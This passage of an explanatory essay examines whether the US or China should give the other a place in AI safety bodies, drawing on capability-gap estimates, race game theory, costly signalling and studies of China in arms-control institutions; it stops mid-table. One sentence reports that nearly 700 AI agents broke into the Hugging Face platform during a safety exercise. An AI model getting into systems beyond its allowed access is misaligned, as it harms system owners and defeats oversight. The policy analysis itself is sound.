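# Inviting a rival AI power into joint safety arrangements

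## What would it mean to invite a rival AI power into a safety arrangement?

The most capable AI systems come almost entirely from the United States and China. Both governments regard a lead in AI as a strategic advantage, and both are exposed to AI accidents, including those that begin in the other country. One proposed response is for a state, or a group of allied states, to give its main rival a regular place in its AI safety arrangements. This place can range from a seat at expert meetings to full membership of an international body. Partnership falls between the two, giving the rival a standing role with some rights, such as consultation, observation or joint work, but not a full member's vote or guarantees.

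Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, was the highest-scoring public model in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Fable 5.2 will probably no longer count as frontier AI a year from now.

Race risk is the added chance of disaster when developers or states cut safety to avoid falling behind a rival. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants AI companies to slow down. But he holds that American companies can slow only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects that kept their speed would otherwise pull ahead. On that reasoning, a developer with a seven-month lead doesn't have time for a year-long safety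 test, and under pressure will shorten or skip it. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Unilateral action is a step a state takes without its rival's knowledge or consent to gain or protect an advantage. Tom's Hardware reports a mild and fairly open example, in which the US Department of Commerce recently tightened its rules on how data centres lend compute to Chinese customers. (Compute is the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI systems.) More serious cases would be covert or hasty. A government might move its best developers into a secret project, deploy a system before testing is finished, or sabotage the other side's data centres.

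The United States and China are rivals, so either can invite the other. Washington has to decide what place to offer China in bodies that it and its allies lead, such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Beijing has to decide what place to offer the United States in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which opened in Shanghai in July 2026. Each government must also decide whether to accept the other's offer.

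### How far apart the two countries are

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag in months, meaning how long ago the leading American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates this from its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last time the top US model scored no higher, treating a difference of up to one point as a tie. The lag averages seven months and ranges from four to fourteen. The longest lag was the fourteen months it took a Chinese model to pass OpenAI's GPT-4, in May 2024. The series stops around the end of 2025, so it excludes everything that both countries released in 2026.

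Epoch AI's 2026 estimate makes a slightly different comparison, between open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run and test them, and closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Epoch found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months.

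Epoch's comparison of open-weight and closed models can stand in for a comparison of countries because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed. Epoch says its four-month figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because closed laboratories do not always release their strongest systems. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a gap of eight months when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The match may be a coincidence, since CAISI tested a single model with its own set of tests.

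Hacking ability has been measured more directly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. The higher one comes from long simulated attacks on computer networks, in which it matched a model almost seven months older. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance. AISI also warns against applying the result to other skills. The estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April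 2026.

AISI and CAISI (2026) then jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, and the gap looked wider. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the best US models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts, which is enough to worry the owner of a small, badly defended network. The two institutes ran only a few tests and call the results preliminary. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of six to seven months for the gap in hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

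On some other measures the gap almost disappears. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a program that users see. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure compares the top scores on one test, LiveBench, where Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1. It doesn't measure how long the difference would take to close, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

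Seven weeks later, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Part of that gap exists because Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse. A Tom's Hardware journalist projects that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and American companies get better at preventing distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

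China's best public models appear to be four to nine months behind American ones. They are nearly level in some everyday uses but well behind in hacking. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, not those that either country keeps inside a company or a military laboratory. They also don't measure the resources each country has to build its next models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

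### The forms that participation can take

"Inviting China in" could mean anything from asking a professor from Beijing to a workshop to giving the Chinese government a veto. The table lists the forms of participation from loosest to closest. Its entries describe the typical case, since the exact rights would depend on each body's rules.

| Form | What the rival may see | What it may say | What it may block |
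|---|---|---|---|
| Expert dialogue | Published research and whatever the participants choose to bring | Anything, though the experts commit no government | Nothing |
| Incident channel | The warnings that the other government decides to send | Its own warnings, questions and replies | Nothing |
| Observer seat | Selected papers and the work of particular groups | Expert comment, without a part in decisions | Nothing |
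| Adherence to a body's rules without a seat | The published rules, but not the discussions behind them | Nothing inside the body | Nothing, though it can stop following the rules |
| Standing partnership council | Whatever the members bring to the council | Its full position, as a government, at regular meetings | Joint decisions of the council, if these need consensus, but not what the members decide among themselves |
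| Full membership | Everything that members share | Anything, including proposals for new rules | Decisions, by its vote, or alone where the body works by consensus |

An expert dialogue requires the least of a government, which need not even send an official. An incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack, requires more. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set one up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that he expects a typical trigger to be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) getting into websites in either country without permission. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models had already done something similar inside the United States, breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

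Triolo points out that such a line is useful only if each government requires its own companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise it will have nothing to pass on. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they share it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects they would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson adds that any incident involving the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a modest step meant to prevent misunderstanding without limiting either side's weapons or capabilities.

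*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) contains the most detailed scheme for membership of a safety body. Published in November 2024, just before the Network first met, it proposes three tiers. Core members would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the Network shares, which would require strong cybersecurity. Associate members would join working groups, see some of the shared material and take part in some decisions without a vote. Observers would contribute to particular projects but have no formal part in decisions. The proposal came from outside the Network, which had no formal membership rules at the time.

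One proposal for involving China was to admit particular Chinese participants as associates or observers: prominent individuals, university centres and organisations that do technical safety research. Who is admitted matters as much as whether they join as associates or observers. A university laboratory admitted as an observer can explain its research, but it cannot commit the Chinese government to anything, and the government may learn only what the laboratory passes on.

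Adherence without a seat is hard to place on the scale. A state that declares it will follow a body's rules takes on more obligations than an observer does, but it gets less information and has no say when the members rewrite those rules. It ranks as closer than an observer seat in the table because it affects the state's own conduct. It requires little of the members, who share no documents and give up no votes.

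A standing partnership council, like the one NATO once had with Russia, reverses that bargain. The outsider gets regular meetings, a voice at government level and some control over what the council does jointly. The members keep their own body, where they can still meet and decide without the outsider. The outsider's influence therefore depends on how much business the members are willing to bring to the council before they have decided.

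Even a full member of a safety body sees only what the other members share, such as a method for testing models or a common definition of an AI incident. Membership does not give it access to the systems a rival's companies are training unless the members have also agreed on inspections.

### What an offer has to achieve

Whether any of these places is worth offering or accepting depends on three questions. The first is whether participation changes incentives. It could provide assurance, meaning evidence that lets one state believe the other will also hold back if it does. A place that provides no such evidence may improve relations between the two governments without changing their reasons to race.

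States have given rivals limited roles in security bodies before. The details of those bargains (who could speak, who could block decisions, what happened in a crisis) are the closest thing we have to a test of inviting a rival into an AI safety arrangement.

Verification means checking that a state is keeping a commitment, in a way the other side can trust. It depends on the detection probability, the chance that the other side notices a breach in time to respond. With AI that chance may be low, because much of what matters happens inside data centres and in unreleased models. Closer inspection would raise it, but an inspection intrusive enough to show compliance may also expose secrets that the rival can exploit. This transparency–security trade-off limits which promises two AI rivals can sensibly make to each other, whatever seats they hold.

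## When does a state race, and what would make it hold back?

Two states are developing frontier AI, and each has to choose between racing and holding back. Holding back means taking the time that safety work needs, even though the rival could use that time to get ahead. Each state chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table gives each state a score, called a payoff, for every outcome. The payoff of the state choosing the row is listed first, and the numbers are illustrative.

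| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back, because they still get powerful AI and run less risk of a disaster. If only one holds back, it falls behind and gets nothing. The state that races takes the lead, but its payoff is 3 rather than 4 because racing makes an accident more likely, and the accident would hurt it too.

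Whether a state should race depends on the probability, p, that it thinks its rival will hold back. Holding back has an expected value of 4p, and racing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so holding back is at least as good when p is 2/3 or more. A state that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will hold back will race, even though it would prefer that nobody did, while a state that is 70 per cent confident will hold back. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Assurance can be enough to prevent a race in a stag hunt, because evidence that raises a government's confidence from 60 to 70 per cent leads it to hold back without any reward or punishment.

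If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government might see things this way if it believed that the first state to build a certain system would gain a lasting military advantage. The expected payoff from racing is now 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back, whatever p is. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. Assurance can reduce the gain from racing from 2 points to 1, but cannot eliminate it.

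A joint safety arrangement can remove the incentive to race if taking part carries a benefit, b, that a state loses if its partners catch it racing. Let d be the probability that they catch it. A state that expects the other to hold back gets 4 + b if it does the same, and 5 + (1 − d)b on average if it races, so it holds back if d × b is at least 1. If b is 2, the partners must have at least an even chance of detecting a breach. If they would detect only one breach in five, b would have to be at least 5, which is more than the 4 points that mutual restraint is worth without the benefit.

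A state that doubts its rival will hold back needs a larger d × b, which in general must be at least 2 − p. If b = 2 and the state gives its rival even odds of holding back, d must be at least three quarters. The same arrangement achieves more in the milder game, where the payoff from racing alone is 3. With b = 2 and d = 1/2, a state needs to be only one-third confident that its rival will hold back, down from two-thirds.

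### Beliefs, payoffs and detection

An invitation can therefore work by changing what a state believes about its rival, what it gains from each outcome, or how likely it is to get caught.

The race for the atomic bomb shows how much a state's beliefs about its rival matter. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Correcting a false belief won't make a state hold back if it has since found other reasons to continue the project.

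An arrangement could make restraint more rewarding, for example by helping members test their models, or it could make racing less rewarding. The benefit b restrains a state only if its partners can take it away and are willing to. A state that has already learned a testing method keeps it after expulsion. Continued access to new results is a more effective benefit, because an expelled state loses all future results. The partners may also hesitate to expel a member whose cooperation they need, and a member that expects them to hesitate will give b less weight.

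A state that races can expect to lose the benefit b multiplied by the probability d that its partners catch it, so even a large benefit does little to deter racing when d is close to zero, as it may be for AI. False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the partners wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability f, a state that holds back may still lose the benefit, and the condition for holding back becomes (d − f) × b ≥ 1. With b = 2, a 50% chance of catching a racer is enough if there are no false alarms, but too low if there is a 10% chance of expelling an innocent partner.

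Threats depend on detection in the same way. In the game, a penalty of 2 for being caught racing has the same effect as losing a benefit of 2. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt, think such a standoff is stable only if countries can see a great deal of each other's projects. Each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in rival governments. They also think the risk of war in this world is high. An arrangement based on benefits needs visibility as well, but a false accusation would end a partnership rather than destroy a data centre.

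### How much safety does a race cost?

The game above treats racing as a yes-or-no choice and ignores who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team, which could be a company or a country, decide how much safety to give up. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

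The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score. One point will often change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 1, but rarely if they range from 0 to 10.

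Armstrong and colleagues then calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, two teams both choose a safety level of μ/2e (or 1, if that is lower). Neither can tell whether skipping precautions would change who wins, so both are fairly careful. When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + e) (or 1, if that is lower). Weak teams therefore take more risk to improve their chances, while strong teams take more precautions because they expect to win anyway.

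When every capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the capability gap between the teams, Δ, and the enmity between them, e. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, or cut its own safety to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still stay in front. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 per cent risk of disaster to keep its lead.

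Putting numbers into these formulas for two teams gives the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when laboratories don't know even their own capability, but no one could adopt that as a policy because they already have some idea of how good they are. A joint body could let laboratories learn their rivals' capabilities, so the useful comparison is between knowing only your own capability and knowing your rival's as well. Where skill matters a lot, sharing this information raises the risk, from 33 to 42 per cent in the top row, but where enmity is moderate and cutting corners often decides the race, it lowers the risk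 from 56 to 42 per cent.

The reason is that when capabilities are private, only weak teams gamble, so a reckless winner requires both teams to be weak. When capabilities are public, a reckless winner requires only a close race, which two strong teams can also have. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the race is close.

The number of teams also matters. With five teams instead of two, the 42 per cent in the top row rises to 67 per cent. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would still leave several developers in each country competing with each other, unless each government also restrained its own companies.

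### When does knowing more about a rival help?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the state with the higher score always wins, so in a near-tie the smallest cut in safety settles the race. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the state with the lower score some chance of winning. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20.

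Higher decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety gives a bigger advantage. It also determines whether openness helps. In an example with enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below 6, and more dangerous when it was above 6. Public information is dangerous when states are nearly tied. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, nearly tied states soon stop taking risks, because a small cut in safety no longer gains them much. Weak states that don't know their rival's capabilities change their behaviour more slowly. So at low decisiveness, the main effect of openness is that states with very different capabilities learn of the gap and compete less.

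Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information might have prevented that race. They present the space race as the opposite case. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, sped up the American programme.

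These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since each was chosen to fit one combination of gap and information. The missile race still has a lesson for AI, because American officials had plenty of Soviet claims but no way to check them.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness in new fields, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and the United States was spending heavily on the project. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about language models could make governments race for no good reason. Frontier models have since improved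 mostly through successive versions of similar designs, which suggests higher decisiveness by their criterion. But m depends on what a lead of a few months is worth to a government, and nobody has measured that.

Two extensions of the model are relevant to AI. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states choose less safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while part of the outcome depends on the other's. AI fits this version better, since either country's systems can cause an accident long before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they fear a disaster. A cautious state then takes more risks against a reckless rival than against another cautious one. They suggest, extrapolating from research on war casualties, that democracies are the cautious ones, but the result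 holds whenever two governments weigh a disaster differently.

### When can safety research make a race worse?

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that joint safety research can backfire, even though it looks like the least controversial thing two rivals could do together. In the paper's model, states learn over time and can wait before deploying a technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and sees the other's level. At every turn it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or deploy nothing and keep learning. A state can deploy safely once it reaches the top level, so the danger is that one of them deploys before then.

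Making the most powerful version safer reduces the chance that any one deployment causes a disaster, but it also makes states more willing to deploy it. This is risk compensation, as when drivers speed up because they are wearing seat belts. Stafford and colleagues give a case with one state ahead and enmity at 0.3. If each deployment of the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster, both states can agree to wait while the gap between them lasts. Between 17 and 20 per cent, only the laggard waits. Below 17 per cent, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Joint research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall risk of disaster, even though each deployment would be safer. A much larger improvement would lower the overall risk again.

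Bitter rivals will already be deploying dangerous systems, so any improvement in safety is more likely to reduce the overall risk. Oddly, this means that sharing a partial safety advance is less likely to backfire between bitter rivals than between mild ones. Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to consider delaying the release of small advances until they add up to a large one. They also suggest working on the safety of weaker systems, which could draw states away from the most powerful ones. Their advice concerns weapons and other tools of state power. It applies less to a flaw in a system that millions of people already use, because it is too late to discourage that system's deployment.

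In the same model, a state that is hopelessly behind gives up. One that is behind but capable may gamble if it hates the thought of losing and its less advanced technology has a decent chance of working. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely and might become more careful. When enmity is lower, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win with, the laggard waits, and the risk increases if it draws level. An arrangement that helps the laggard learn could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on the case. Stafford and colleagues do not recommend that other countries try to adjust the gap. They think reducing enmity, including through institutions that build trust, may work better.

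A leader can also share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager modelled a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. The shared discoveries correspond to b. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

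### How can a state show that its restraint is sincere?

In the game at the start of this section, a state that gets 3 from racing alone would like to hold back if it could trust its rival. A state that gets 5 from racing alone would exploit a rival that trusted it. The two look alike from outside, and both would say that they want cooperation. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explained that to set itself apart, a trustworthy state has to do something that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating. He applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

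Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe states that choose twice whether to cooperate. They choose first on a smaller issue, see what the other did, and then choose again on a more important one. The first round's stakes must be intermediate for cooperation to show that a state is trustworthy. An untrustworthy state will also cooperate if the stakes are trivial, so that it can cheat when more is at stake, and even a trustworthy state won't take the risk if they are very high.

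The range follows from their payoffs. Both types lose 1 if the other state exploits them and get 0 if neither cooperates. Trustworthy states get 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while untrustworthy states get 1 and 2 respectively. If t, the initial probability that the rival is trustworthy, is below one half, a trustworthy state won't cooperate without further evidence. The first round then separates the two types if its stakes are between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times those of the main issue in the second round. If t is one quarter, the first round must be worth between 50 and 100 per cent of the main issue. If t is one tenth, the range is 20 to 25 per cent.

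A suitable first step therefore exists at every level of distrust, as Kydd stresses. But the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when distrust is deep, and governments cannot measure t or the stakes to within a few percentage points. The guarantee also depends on the payoffs. In this section's own game, an untrustworthy state gains more from successful cheating than a trustworthy one gains from cooperation. With those payoffs, the same calculation gives no workable first step when t is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Kydd's result accordingly requires trustworthy states to be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

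Yoder and Haynes tested the theory by having people play the game in a laboratory. Players with trustworthy payoffs recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But they cooperated much less often than the theory implies, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. Even the clearest signals left players unsure about each other. Government officials have more time and better information than laboratory subjects, but they also have more to lose, so they probably wouldn't do much better.

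Most workshop invitations are weak evidence of a government's intentions. A state that planned to race would send or accept one just as readily, because it gives up almost nothing by doing so. Letting the other side's experts examine a model before release would be more convincing, since a state with something to hide would avoid it. Promptly reporting an embarrassing accident would also be more convincing. A government could send an even stronger signal by opening its most secret project straight away, but none is likely to risk that with a rival it distrusts.

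### What decides whether an invitation helps or harms?

The race models seem to be a reason not to tell a rival too much, while the worked game and Kydd's theory depend on telling it more, but the two concern different information. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, states learn how capable their rivals are. Assurance requires them to learn how their rivals are behaving, for example whether a developer really delayed a release to finish its tests. An arrangement that reveals conduct without revealing much about capability could provide assurance without telling two close rivals how close they are. The separation will never be perfect, since safety test results usually show something of what a model can do.

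The race models also leave out agreements. In them, each state learns about its rival and then does whatever suits it best. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could have a different role if each state could make its restraint depend on what the other does. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Their finding that openness may raise risk is strongest for an arrangement that publishes capabilities and requires nothing of its members, and much weaker for one in which members make commitments that the others can check.

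The two governments may have different payoffs. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 to one government and 3 to the other. The first will race whatever it believes about the second, and the second, if it knows this, will race as well. Better assurance about the second government would not change either decision. The benefit of participation, b, has to be large enough for the government that is more tempted to race, which could be either one. Washington might think that its lead is worth almost any sacrifice to defend, or Beijing might see a breakthrough as its only chance of escaping American pressure. The value of b also differs between them. Beijing might value a seat in a body led by Washington more than Washington would value a seat in one led by Beijing, or the reverse.

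The benefits members receive can change the race. Knowledge that makes a distant laggard competitive may lead it to gamble when it had given up. A modest advance in safety may encourage both sides to go ahead with deployment they had been putting off. Benefits that don't make anyone's models more powerful, such as warnings about accidents or a say in common standards, avoid the first problem. But they are usually worth less, so they need a higher probability of detection to have the same effect.

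Enmity is the only factor whose effect has the same direction in all three race models. Reducing it sometimes makes no difference, but it never makes a race more dangerous. An invitation that made each government less afraid of the other's success could therefore help under any of the conditions described here, even if it involved no disclosure or payment. However, the models don't explain how enmity changes, so only the record of real institutions can show whether regular contact within a shared institution reduces it.

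## Do states behave differently once they take part in an institution?

In the worked game, each government's preferences stay fixed, and an institution can change only what a government expects of its rival or what it loses by racing. In real governments, officials who spend years working with foreigners may come to see their country's interests differently, which political scientists call socialisation. Socialisation could therefore change a government's preferences, which assurance cannot do. If officials came to value racing alone at 3 instead of 5, they would hold back once they trusted the rival enough.

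### How contact could change a government

In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston describes three ways that taking part in an institution could change a state's behavior. In one, mimicking, a newcomer copies what the others do before deciding whether it agrees with them, because copying is the safest way to behave in an unfamiliar place. Mimicking can have lasting effects. For example, a delegation that has to submit technical papers needs specialists to write them, so its government trains people whose careers then depend on the institution.

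In social influence, a state goes along with a group because it wants approval or fears criticism, even if its officials privately think the group is wrong. This requires that the state care what the group thinks and that the group can see what the state does. Persuasion changes what officials believe. It should work best in small, informal bodies where nobody is under pressure, and on officials who are new to a subject and don't yet have firm views.

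The difference between persuasion and social influence matters most when a state can act in secret. A persuaded official will argue for restraint at home even when no foreigners can hear, but one who only wants to avoid criticism has no reason to hold back inside a hidden data centre. Social influence therefore depends on detection, as do the penalties in the game.

### China in arms-control bodies, 1980–2000

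Johnston looked for all three processes among Chinese diplomats in four settings: the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, talks on a nuclear test ban, talks on landmines and other conventional weapons, and a regional security forum in Asia. He interviewed Chinese officials and foreign diplomats who had dealt with them, and used official statements and the writings of Chinese specialists.

China had very few arms-control experts when it took its seat in Geneva in 1980. Its delegation learned to work the way other delegations did, and the number of specialists at home grew to support it. In 1997 the foreign ministry set up an arms-control department. Johnston treats the early part of this history as mimicking.

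Johnston's main case of social influence is China's acceptance of the nuclear test ban. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would leave China with much less data than the United States for designing new warheads. Nobody paid China to accept the ban or seriously threatened to punish a refusal. China had demanded an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, but almost no other delegations supported it. China dropped the demand in June 1996 and signed the treaty in September. Johnston argues that Chinese leaders did not want the world to see China as the country that had wrecked a popular treaty.

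China accepted tighter rules on the use of landmines in 1996, but it refused to join the complete ban that many other countries signed the following year. The United States and Russia were among the countries that also stayed out. By contrast, refusing the test ban would have left China nearly alone among the nuclear powers.

Johnston's evidence for persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) started in 1994. Chinese officials arrived suspecting that other countries would use the forum against China. Within a few years, the officials who worked on the forum described regional security talks as good for China and defended them inside their own government. In 1997 China co-chaired a meeting on confidence-building measures in Beijing. The forum was a good setting for persuasion because it worked by consensus and could not force anyone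 to do anything.

Johnston concludes that growing contact with other diplomats led Chinese officials to accept more restrictive commitments. The test ban is his strongest case because China had a clear military reason to refuse. But China rushed through a last series of tests before signing, and perhaps no longer needed many more. It was also still repairing its reputation after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and it depended on foreign trade. A government may want a good image because it cares about status or because a bad one costs money, and it may behave the same way in either case.

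The evidence for persuasion covers a small group of diplomats and a forum that required little of China. Foreign ministries could also choose people for these posts who are already cooperative, in which case the institution would not have changed their views. Companies and armed forces make many of the decisions about AI, so the people who most need persuading may never attend the meetings. Restraint in one area also doesn't necessarily spread to others. The test ban doesn't limit how many warheads a country has, and China has greatly enlarged its arsenal since Johnston's study ended.

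### Do states that share organisations fight less?

Researchers test whether institutions affect states in general by comparing thousands of pairs of states. For each pair in each year, they usually record whether there was a militarised dispute, meaning that one state threatened or used force against the other. A state can race to develop AI without threatening anyone, so these studies are better evidence about hostility between states than about whether states cut corners on safety.

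The early results contradicted each other. *Power Positions* (Hafner-Burton and Montgomery, 2006) recounts that John Oneal and Bruce Russett found fewer disputes between states that belonged to more of the same organisations. Other researchers then controlled for how long each pair of states had been at peace, and found more disputes between states that shared more organisations. Shared membership gives states more opportunities to cooperate but also more to argue about.

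One explanation is that a plain count gives a body that sets postal rates the same weight as one that settles border disputes. *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom, 2004) sorted organisations by what they could do. The weakest mainly held meetings. Stronger ones had a permanent bureaucracy and formal procedures, and the strongest could mediate, rule on disputes or withhold money. When Boehmer and colleagues counted all organisations alike, and allowed for how many diplomatic missions each state sent and received, shared membership made no significant difference to disputes. Organisations with a security mandate and well-developed institutions did reduce them. Boehmer and colleagues also expected organisations to achieve less when their members' interests were far apart, which is discouraging for a body that includes both China and the United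 States.

Shannon, Morey and Boehmke (2010), in *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Duration*, studied how long disputes lasted between 1950 and 2000. Disputes were shorter when the two sides took part in more of the same organisations, even after accounting for which states get into disputes. The effect came from organisations designed to help states keep their promises. Those that could only improve the flow of information had no effect. An expert dialogue on AI safety would resemble the second kind, although information might do more to prevent a dispute than to end one.

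An institution's effect on a state may also depend on who the other members are. Pevehouse and Russett (2006), in *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, found that organisations made up mostly of democracies helped keep the peace. They suggest that such bodies make promises more credible, help settle disputes and socialise their members. On this account, a body of democracies that admitted China would still be mostly democratic, but a body of only China and the United States would lack the democratic majority that Pevehouse and Russett think matters.

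Hafner-Burton and Montgomery looked instead at where each state stands in the whole network of organisations. They studied pairs of states from 1885 to 1992, with 149,403 observations, and controlled for trade, democracy, alliances, military strength and distance. For each year, they counted the organisations that each pair of states shared. They then grouped states with similar patterns of shared membership into clusters, and gave each state a prestige score, the sum of its shared memberships with every other state.

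The table shows the estimated chance that a pair of states would have a dispute in a given year. Features not named in a row are set to their averages.

| Pair of states | Chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
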